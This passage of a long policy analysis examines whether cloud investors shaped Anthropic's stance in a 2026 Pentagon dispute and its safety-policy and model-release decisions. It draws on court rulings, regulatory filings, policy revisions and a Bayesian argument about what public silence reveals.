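After the designation became formal, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said that Claude would stay on their platforms for customers' work outside the Pentagon, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that they said this through spokespeople answering reporters and issued no public statements. Amazon added that it was helping its Pentagon customers move to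 other models on its cloud, so it could keep much of that business without Claude.

These brief statements probably helped Anthropic more than the trade group's letter did. Worried customers could see that three large defence contractors thought it legal to keep selling Claude. The three companies also took some risk by choosing the narrow reading of the order while Hegseth's broader post still stood.

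Microsoft went further and, on 10 March, asked the federal court in California to suspend the designation temporarily, arguing that it imposed "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" on companies that, like Microsoft, build on Anthropic's models, GeekWire reported. Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026) explains that a ban would have hurt contractors that had built Claude deeply into their products. Microsoft also argued that a pause would give the two sides time to reach "a negotiated resolution", according to Gizmodo. So the cloud investor that supported Anthropic most openly was hoping for a settlement, like the investors who spoke to Reuters.

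Anthropic had brought a second case in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the outside briefs filed there. Four trade groups supported Anthropic, including CCIA, which had defended Amazon's investment before the CMA. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, in a personal capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed nothing in that case under their own names.

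Microsoft owned much less of Anthropic than Amazon or Google did, so the size of an investor's stake doesn't explain which one filed a court brief. Microsoft's use of Claude in products it sells to the government is a better explanation. If that is right, Microsoft filed the brief to protect its own sales, and it might have been just as happy if Anthropic had ended the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

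In the April deals described earlier, Amazon and Google both put more money into Anthropic and promised much more. By then a judge in California had suspended government measures against Anthropic, so investing was less risky than it had been in early March. Still, neither company seems to have punished Anthropic for endangering its investment.

### How the dispute stands in late 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California judge suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also held that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. For the cloud investors, this was the most important part of the ruling because it removed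 the threat to their own dealings with the company.

The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the designation under the second law. It declined to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

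For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other customers can use it freely. In September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet other parts of the government have worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

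Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic argued in its October petition that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. So Anthropic was still defending its refusal in the month it filed to list its shares.

### What investor influence would predict

If the cloud investors had strong influence over Anthropic, it would probably have dropped the limits or faced consequences for keeping them. If their influence was weak, Anthropic might have changed its tone and wording but not its position. If they had no influence, Anthropic would have acted as it did whatever they wanted.

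| | Strong influence | Weak influence | No influence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two limits | Anthropic drops them | It keeps them but may soften the wording | It keeps them unless it changes its own mind | It kept them |
| Amodei's tone | Conciliatory before the deadline | Softer after investors complain | Unaffected by complaints | Softer in public from 3 March |
| Cost of refusing | Investors delay compute or withhold money | Little or none | None | No known penalty, and new money in April |

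These events are evidence against the view that cloud investors had strong influence over Anthropic. Anthropic faced a threat to billions of dollars of revenue and, by Amodei's account, could have avoided it by deleting one phrase. It refused, even though it badly needed its cloud investors for the large new compute and funding deals it was about to agree with Amazon and Google. An investor able to dictate Anthropic's limits would have had strong reason to do so that week.

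It is harder to tell whether investors had a weak influence or none. On 3 March Amodei told investors at a Morgan Stanley event that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "much more in common than we have differences". According to AllMind's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, he later apologised for the leaked memo, which had accused the administration of punishing Anthropic for not praising or donating to Trump. Investors who disliked his manner would have welcomed both the remark and the apology. But Amodei had been courteous in his private emails to the Pentagon since December and had his own reasons for wanting to avoid a ban, so he may have done both without pressure from investors.

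If Anthropic made a concession to investors, it was most likely in the contract talks. On the morning of 4 March, while investors were urging a settlement, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, thanked Amodei for a quick draft and wrote that "we are very close here". If Amodei had softened either limit in that draft because investors asked him to, that would be good evidence of weak influence. Michael's message doesn't show which side had changed its position. Five days later Anthropic sued, and Michael saw little chance of reviving the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

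OpenAI also depended on cloud investors, but it accepted a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes". Altman said the contract still ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Amodei thought its safeguards were mostly for show. The two labs had similar investors but responded differently to the same demand, which suggests that their managers' views mattered more than their investors'. The comparison is rough, though, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, would have had to back down from a public refusal.

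### Why the refusal is a limited test

Public support made it harder for Anthropic to yield. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer be seen to give in without alienating employees and customers. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation, and its order, published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially by refusing. An investor who cared only about money might therefore have wanted Anthropic to hold firm. A safety team that asks for three more weeks of testing has no such public support.

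The dispute was also about terms of use rather than a release date. Loosening those terms is a form of commercialisation too, but the two limits in dispute affected one customer that provided about 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Delaying a new model affects sales to every customer, and the cloud providers take a fee on many of those sales. They might tolerate Anthropic's refusal to loosen the limits and still press hard against a delay.

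The timing also weakens the evidence. Most of the reported contacts between Anthropic and its investors took place after Amodei had announced his refusal, when the investors were trying to limit the damage. If Jassy or anyone at Google gave an opinion in January, when Anthropic could still have changed course quietly, it has not become public.

Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a refusal than a concession. Anthropic's two limits became famous because it kept them. The court mentioned only briefly that Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military use. There is no evidence that a cloud investor asked for that, and Anthropic may have thought those restrictions unnecessary. But Amazon was supplying Claude to the Pentagon at the time and stood to gain from fewer restrictions. A request from Amazon during those negotiations would have attracted far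 less attention than the public fight that followed.

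## Release decisions and safety policies over time

A private request from a cloud investor might be undetectable in any single decision, but many such requests could produce a pattern. If Amazon and Google were pushing Anthropic to commercialise faster, Anthropic would probably have loosened its safety rules or sped up its releases around the times it signed deals with them.

### Anthropic's deals, releases and rules

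Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary document on how it will handle catastrophic risks from its models. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the dates of the first five versions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect that April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

| Period | Investments, cloud deals and listing | Main releases | Safety policy |
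|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to March 2023 | Google invests $300m and becomes preferred cloud provider | First Claude model | None published |
| September to October 2023 | Amazon promises up to $4bn (25 September); Google promises up to $2bn (October) | | First RSP (19 September) |
| October to November 2024 | Amazon promises another $4bn (November) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RSP 2.0 (15 October) |
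| January to May 2025 | Google invests about $1bn more (January) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude 4 | RSP 2.1 (31 March) and 2.2 (14 May) |
| October to November 2025 | Google agrees to supply up to a million chips; Microsoft promises up to $5bn | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| February 2026 | $30bn funding round led by financial investors | Claude Opus 4.6 | RSP 3.0 (24 February) |
| April to May 2026 | Amazon and Google invest $15bn (April), then join a larger round (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only | RSP 3.1 (2 April) |
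| June to July 2026 | Draft registration statement (1 June) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | RSP 3.4 (8 July) |
| September 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Amodei calls for a slowdown (12 September) |
| October to November 2026 | Registration statement (26 October); listing, with Google buying more shares (19 November) | Pause in general releases of new frontier models (30 November) | Six-week delay in training the next model |

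Anthropic's first RSP does not fit the idea of investor pressure. The company published it six days before Amazon announced its investment, so it was probably negotiating with Amazon while writing rules that could force it to stop selling a model.

Anthropic has also made so many deals that some policy changes would fall close to one by chance. It announced a new investment or large contract with a cloud investor in nine of the 39 months from September 2023 to November 2026. Including the months just before and after those, 18 of the 39 months were close to a deal, so a policy change on a random date would have had a 46% chance of being close to one. Three of the seven versions in the table (43%) were close to a deal. Including versions 3.2 and 3.3, from the spring or early summer of 2026, would probably make it five out of nine, but that is still too few cases to distinguish the pattern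 from chance.

The two revisions that most clearly loosened the policy, in May 2025 and February 2026, were not close in time to a cloud deal by this measure. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by the most sophisticated insiders. It released Claude 4 eight days later, so the launch is a more likely reason for the change than investor pressure. The February 2026 revision came two months before the April deals, but Anthropic may already have been negotiating them and could have been anticipating what Amazon and Google wanted.

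Version 2.0, which came out a month before Amazon's second investment, is harder to classify. Anthropic raised the maximum time between full assessments of a model's abilities from three months to six, because it thought the shorter interval made teams prioritise frequent testing. But it also added a danger threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### The February 2026 revision

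Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model could help someone with modest skills make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards first, however long that took.

In version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry list unilaterally. Its own goals are in a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic (2026) called them "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

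Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet done so. It makes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest.

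The revision also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees a more direct say over a release than the governance documents do. The policy also requires a designated officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, so that officer should see a cloud contract that sets a release date.

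Anthropic explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also thought that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace.

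Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which quotes the interview, notes that Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month as its $30 billion funding round. New shareholders would probably have seen a promise to stop as a risk to their investment. But financial investors led that round, so the timing suggests pressure from shareholders in general more than from cloud providers.

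Even if an investor had asked for the change, Anthropic would be unlikely to have named it as a reason. But Anthropic's concern about competitors was not new, since earlier versions of the policy already let it lower its requirements if another company went ahead without comparable safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI partly accepted the case for the revision. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

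### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, so all three cloud investors could use the model before the public could.

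On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The company expected that many others might have equally capable models within six to 12 months. A week later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

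For about two months, the cloud providers could not resell Anthropic's best model to most of their customers. Amazon and Google still invested $15 billion in Anthropic within weeks of its decision to limit the release. An investor that wanted early, wide sales could have made its money conditional on a full launch, but no published terms suggest that Amazon or Google did.

But the restriction hurt the cloud investors less than it hurt most of Anthropic's customers. Hackers were likely to attack the providers' own systems, so the providers gained from having the model first. A restricted launch also needs less compute, which Anthropic was short of that spring, so it might have had to limit sales for a while even if the model had been harmless.

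The end of the restriction also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), eight days before it released Fable 5. It had an obvious reason to want its best model on sale before approaching public investors, but it may simply have finished the safeguards.

### The call to slow down, and what Anthropic would do alone

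On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that those governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Amodei blamed a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", a phrase that could cover pressure from competitors and customers as well as investors.

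Six days later, *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering launching a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026) gives more of the same Reuters story. In one company's data, Astra already accounted for about 13% of businesses' AI spending, against about 8% for Claude Fable. Some investors told Reuters they were reassessing whether Anthropic still led the market for business AI tools. A person familiar with the discussions said Anthropic was also assessing the new model's safety.

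The change was larger in usage on the developer platform OpenRouter. 潘, in *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战*, reports that Anthropic held more than half of that usage from January to June and about 35% in the first week of September.

This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure on a release decision, but the pressure came from a competitor, customers and prospective investors. The Reuters report does not attribute the plan to Amazon or Google. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors* that Anthropic had to persuade public investors that Claude was competitive while showing that it was willing to move slower than it could.

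In its registration statement that October, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said it would manage these risks through the RSP and the safety roadmap (虎嗅网, 2026, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*). Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and he counted embedded evaluators as the one exception. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

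Anthropic then went further alone than that reading suggested. On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced several voluntary steps, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists:

- a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training of the next model
- a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable
- a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve
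- a transfer of more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards

Amodei called these steps experiments, and the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Still, six weeks is a substantial delay if American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as he described them in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

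Anthropic talked about speeding up before the listing and slowed down after it. That order fits pressure from prospective shareholders better than pressure from Amazon or Google, whose contracts hardly changed over that period. But Anthropic had planned to start the training in November, so it may have decided on the delay before listing.

The delay cost the cloud investors little at first. Anthropic still owes them its minimum payments, which come to about $3.9 billion every six weeks. The providers may lose some resale fees later if the next model arrives late. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $14 billion to the value of Amazon's stake. Shareholders may have been reacting to something else, such as Amodei's proposals for laws that would also slow competitors.

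Parekh writes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, a cloud investor in Anthropic, publicly backed the September proposal within hours, as did Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, another investor in Anthropic, disagreed. Nadella's support required little of Microsoft because most of the plan depended on governments, but it would be surprising from an investor known only for wanting speed.

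Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answered in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei was complaining about. He thought a race for market share and investors' money was likely to produce the worst outcomes, and did not want the companies to regulate themselves.

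### What staff have said

Several people have left Anthropic or OpenAI over safety, and some have complained about commercial pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned two weeks before the company published RSP 3.0. He wrote in his public letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not say who applied the pressure. Another employee quit over safety concerns days before Amodei's September essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

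Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. He blamed OpenAI's priorities and did not mention Microsoft.

Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, described an early test of GPT-4 in India that Microsoft, a cloud investor in OpenAI, ran itself. Neither of them said that Microsoft had asked OpenAI to hurry.

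Kaplan and Amodei attribute the pressure to competition. They are more likely than the researchers who resign to know what Amazon and Google have asked for, but they also have a reason not to criticise companies that Anthropic depends on. The researchers who resign are freer to speak, and the RSP bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But researchers rarely take part in negotiations over data centres, so they may see a deadline without learning who wanted it.

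### Labs with other owners

If cloud investors were the main cause of faster releases and looser policies, labs without them should have been more cautious. The table gives an example from each of five labs.

| Lab | Ownership | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google hold non-voting minority stakes | Dropped its unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models in February 2026 |
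| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the board; Microsoft is a large minority shareholder | Said in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns all of it | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report |
| Meta | A public company that Mark Zuckerberg controls | Planned in 2025 to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews, according to NPR |
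| xAI | Elon Musk controlled it before SpaceX, another of his companies, bought it in 2026 | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report only in August |

Google DeepMind also wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for revising its own policy. The labs had also moved together when they first introduced safety frameworks. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first RSP.

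Meta and xAI have no cloud investor of the kind Anthropic has, and neither was more cautious than Anthropic. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, then missed its own deadline for finishing it. Since these labs have such different owners, competition is the simplest explanation for the behaviour they share. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", which would worry a lab's managers whoever owned its shares.

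The comparison has weaknesses. Alphabet is a cloud provider that fully controls its lab, so Google DeepMind may show what happens when a cloud company has more influence, not less. Musk and Zuckerberg control their companies and can set the pace themselves.

### Why the investors' share is so hard to estimate

The best evidence would be a comparison of Anthropic's releases before and after it took a cloud provider's money, but Google invested before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. OpenAI operated for more than three years before Microsoft invested, but it had almost nothing to sell then.

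Comparing labs with one another does not isolate the cloud investor's influence, because there are only about five labs and at least as many possible causes: cloud investors, competitors, customers, other shareholders and governments. A statistical model with that many causes could fit five labs perfectly without showing which cause mattered.

The causes also tend to occur at the same time. In February 2025 Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its competitors were hurrying to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic raised another $30 billion and, on a single day, dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models and received the Pentagon's ultimatum.

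Finally, comparing labs with and without a cloud investor can miss the investor's influence because labs respond to one another. Suppose Microsoft persuaded OpenAI to release a model two months early, and Anthropic and xAI each brought a launch forward by two months to keep up. All three would have sped up equally, so the comparison would show no effect from having a cloud investor. An analyst relying on it would attribute the whole change to competition, although Microsoft had started it.

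## Why the public record cannot settle the matter

A company's internal documents might show whether it brought a release forward because of a cloud investor or because of a competitor. Outsiders rarely see these documents and mostly have to rely on what the companies publish, what regulators release unredacted, and what lawsuits reveal.

### Terms that stay confidential in official reports

The CMA's published decision on Google and Anthropic leaves out some of the most useful details. It lists three items that Google obtained through its private side letter. The first is a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but the CMA redacted its examples of those issues and all of the other two items. Readers therefore can't tell whether Google had a right to be heard on the release of a model. The decision also omits Google's share of Anthropic's computing in 2023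 and the names of other investors with similar rights.

The FTC staff began their study partly because public information "left gaps" in their understanding of the partnerships. They could demand documents from all five companies, yet their published table of each cloud provider's investment used figures from press reports and company statements.

Cloud providers and AI labs have ordinary commercial reasons to redact their contracts. A provider that gives one lab a discount doesn't want its other customers to see it, and a lab doesn't want competitors to know how much capacity it will have next year. The redactions are therefore not a sign of improper influence, but they would also hide any clause about release dates.

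### How Google's stake in Anthropic became public

For about two years, outsiders had only a rough idea of how much of Anthropic Google owned. Mollman put the stake at roughly 10% in February 2023. THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2025) still put it at 10% in January 2025, after Google had invested much more. The CMA knew the exact percentage but removed it from the decision it published in December 2024.

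The number became public because of a lawsuit over Google's search business. In August 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. The Justice Department then proposed that Google sell any AI products that could compete with search, which could have included its stake in Anthropic. MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the court the proposal had "blindsided" it. Anthropic also asked to take part in the case.

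The public versions of Anthropic's filings had redactions, but Anthropic's law firm sent an unredacted copy to the New York Times, which had argued for more public access to the case. The newspaper published the details in March 2025 in *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic*.

| Detail | Public before March 2025 | In the unredacted filings |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Google's stake | Press estimates of about 10% | 14% |
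| Limit on the stake | Not known | 15% |
| Voting rights | None, according to the CMA and Anthropic's February motion | None |
| Board seats | None, according to the same two documents | None, and no right to send an observer |
| Next investment | Google had lent money through convertible notes | Another $750 million note due in September 2025 |

The lack of votes and board seats was already public. The filings revealed the size of the stake, the cap, the lack of an observer and the planned loan.

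Anthropic wanted Google to keep its shares, so it had reason to stress how little control they gave Google. The figures are probably accurate, because misleading a court risks serious penalties, but they describe only formal rights. In the same filings, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to end the relationship. His statement is evidence of dependence, but the harm that Anthropic's lawyers described was a lower market value and more difficulty raising money, and a forced sale of any large stake could cause both.

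Prosecutors opposed Anthropic's request to submit written testimony from Brown (MediaPost, *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*). In April 2025 the judge refused to let Anthropic provide any input (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). Government lawyers therefore had no occasion to ask Brown in court what Google expected from Anthropic in return for its money.

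Amazon's stake stayed secret for longer than Google's, and people used Google's to estimate it. Siegler, in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, thought Amazon's was likely much larger, while Data Center Dynamics suggested it might not be, since Amazon had invested later. In June 2026 Amazon had still not disclosed its percentage, and Fortune reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens. The prospectus eventually gave the figure, which was slightly higher than Google's. Outsiders had spent three years trying to work out a number that both companies knew exactly. Pressure is much harder to establish, because there may be no document that records it.

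### Influence that leaves no document

Senior executives can settle a sensitive matter by phone. Reuters learned that Andy Jassy of Amazon and Dario Amodei had discussed the Pentagon dispute, but not what they said. Written messages can disappear too. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for a policy that automatically deleted employees' chat messages after a day unless someone chose to keep them. A regulator that demands such messages two years later may find that the relevant ones are gone.

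If a lab's managers anticipate what an investor wants, the investor doesn't have to ask, and the managers may not even realise they are doing it. Suppose a manager moves a launch from May to March, partly because customers are waiting and partly because a contract negotiation with Google begins in April. A year later, the manager remembers only the customers and sincerely denies that Google influenced the decision. An investigator would need a note written at the time to show otherwise, and people rarely write down a worry that all their colleagues share.

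### Why denials and leaks are poor guides

A lab that admitted to taking direction from an investor could lose staff and customers who chose it for its safety mission. The admission might also expose the investor to merger law. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later, when it was trying to loosen the relationship, described several ways Microsoft could influence it. OpenAI had reason to give the first answer whether or not it was true, so that answer is weak evidence.

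The investors also have an accounting reason not to say they have influence. Fortune reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. Under US accounting rules, a shareholder with significant influence over a company usually reports its share of that company's profits or losses instead of changes in the value of its shares. If Amazon said it had such influence, it might not be able to report some of those gains.

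Private messages become public mostly through open conflicts. Microsoft's texts about OpenAI's directors came out because Elon Musk sued, and Amodei's memo about the Pentagon leaked during a public fight. A lab that quietly does what its investor wants gives nobody much reason to sue or call a journalist. The public record therefore probably overstates how often labs resist their investors. However, people in a conflict, such as Musk, often have reason to exaggerate, which biases the record in the other direction.

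### What a quiet year is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much an outsider can learn from seeing no sign of pressure. There are 1,000 labs with cloud investors, and at 300 of them the investor is secretly pushing for earlier releases. Over a year, outsiders see a sign of this pressure at 5% of those 300 labs, and a misleading sign, such as a false rumour, at 1% of the other 700.

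There will then be no visible sign at 285 of the 300 labs under pressure and at 693 of the 700 others. An outsider who looks at one lab and sees nothing should therefore estimate the chance of hidden pressure like this:

285 / (285 + 693) = 29.1%

The probability was 30% before the quiet year, and the year has barely changed it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the revision depends on how much likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. A quiet year is almost equally likely under both, at 95% and 99%.

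A visible sign of pressure would change the estimate far more. Outsiders would see one at 15 labs that are under pressure and seven that are not, so the probability would rise from 30% to 68%. Five years without a sign would lower it from 30% to 26% if each year were independent evidence. But a confidentiality clause that hides pressure this year will hide it next year too, so the probability would fall by less.

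A search of internal documents is more informative, at least if the investor makes requests in writing.

| Evidence, with invented figures | Chance of finding nothing if there is pressure | Chance of finding nothing if there is none | Probability of pressure afterwards (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of news coverage | 95% | 99% | 29% |
| A document search, if the investor makes requests | 50% | 95% | 18% |
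| A document search, if managers only anticipate its wishes | 90% | 95% | 29% |

The CMA's finding that Anthropic was not deferring to Google should therefore count a good deal against the idea that Google was making requests, but much less against the idea that Anthropic's managers were guessing what Google wanted.

Silence is slightly more likely when there is nothing to hide, so critics can't treat it as proof of a cover-up. But it does little to settle the argument. Someone who put the chance of pressure at 10% before a year of silence would put it at 9.6% afterwards, and someone who began at 70% would end at 69.1%.

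The 5% is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can measure how often hidden pressure comes to light, because the cases that stay hidden are never counted. For example, the CMA dated Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI to 2019 but published that finding only in 2025. People had suspected it long before, and Musk had said so publicly in 2020, but they had few documents as evidence.

### What Anthropic must disclose as a listed company

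Since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had to publish quarterly and annual accounts and report major new contracts outside its ordinary business within four business days. Investors have already learned from its registration statement what Amazon's milestones measured, and Zinner used the final prospectus to confirm that $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained.

A listed company must file its material contracts but can black out parts of them. Since April 2019 it has not needed to get permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first (Skadden, 2019), although SEC staff can ask to see the full text afterwards.

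Some contracts may not have to be filed. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, as well as office leases, a chip lease and employee share plans. It lists no general cloud services agreement and no marketplace agreement. A company can usually withhold a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends substantially on that contract. The inventory also doesn't mention Google's side letter. Google's consultation rights may have ended with the listing, as private investors' special rights often do.

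The rules on large shareholders depend mostly on votes. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report, and a holder that may try to influence the company must describe its plans. This is the closest securities law comes to requiring an investor to disclose what it wants from a company. The requirement does not cover non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google don't have to disclose their plans for Anthropic. Anthropic leaves them out of its list of related-party dealings for a similar reason.

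Companies could comply fully with securities law and still reveal little about release dates, because the law requires them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A multibillion-dollar loan qualifies, but a decision to test a model for five weeks instead of eight probably doesn't, and neither does a phone call in which someone at Amazon asked about the delay.

### What the state AI laws reach

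California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers, but none requires a lab to report what its investors ask for.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to ZwillGen, the framework covers the developer's methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, its cybersecurity and its internal governance. Developers must also publish reports on new models, and they can redact trade secrets. The law's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), list competition among the things that transparency can advance, but the law's duties concern safety. A lab that skipped a test its framework had promised could be in breach, whether it did so because Amazon was impatient or because it was careless. If the framework left the length of testing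 to the managers, they could shorten it without breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. From 1 January 2027, it will also require large developers to tell the state who owns them. Under the relevant section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company must list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

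Now that Anthropic is listed, it no longer has to name Amazon and Google on the form. OpenAI will have to name Microsoft if it is still private when it files. New York's officials can find Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic's prospectus, so the omission makes little difference to them in practice. The form covers only ownership, not contracts or contacts with owners.

The Illinois law could reach further because it gives an outsider access to internal documents. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, who must have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a developer's framework must describe how the developer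 makes sure that staff follow the framework.

An auditor who asked why staff had skipped a step might find an email about a cloud provider's deadline. But the auditor's task would be to report the skipped step, and the law, as those summaries describe it, does not require an explanation of who wanted it skipped. If staff followed the framework, the auditor would have no particular reason to open the email.

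### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

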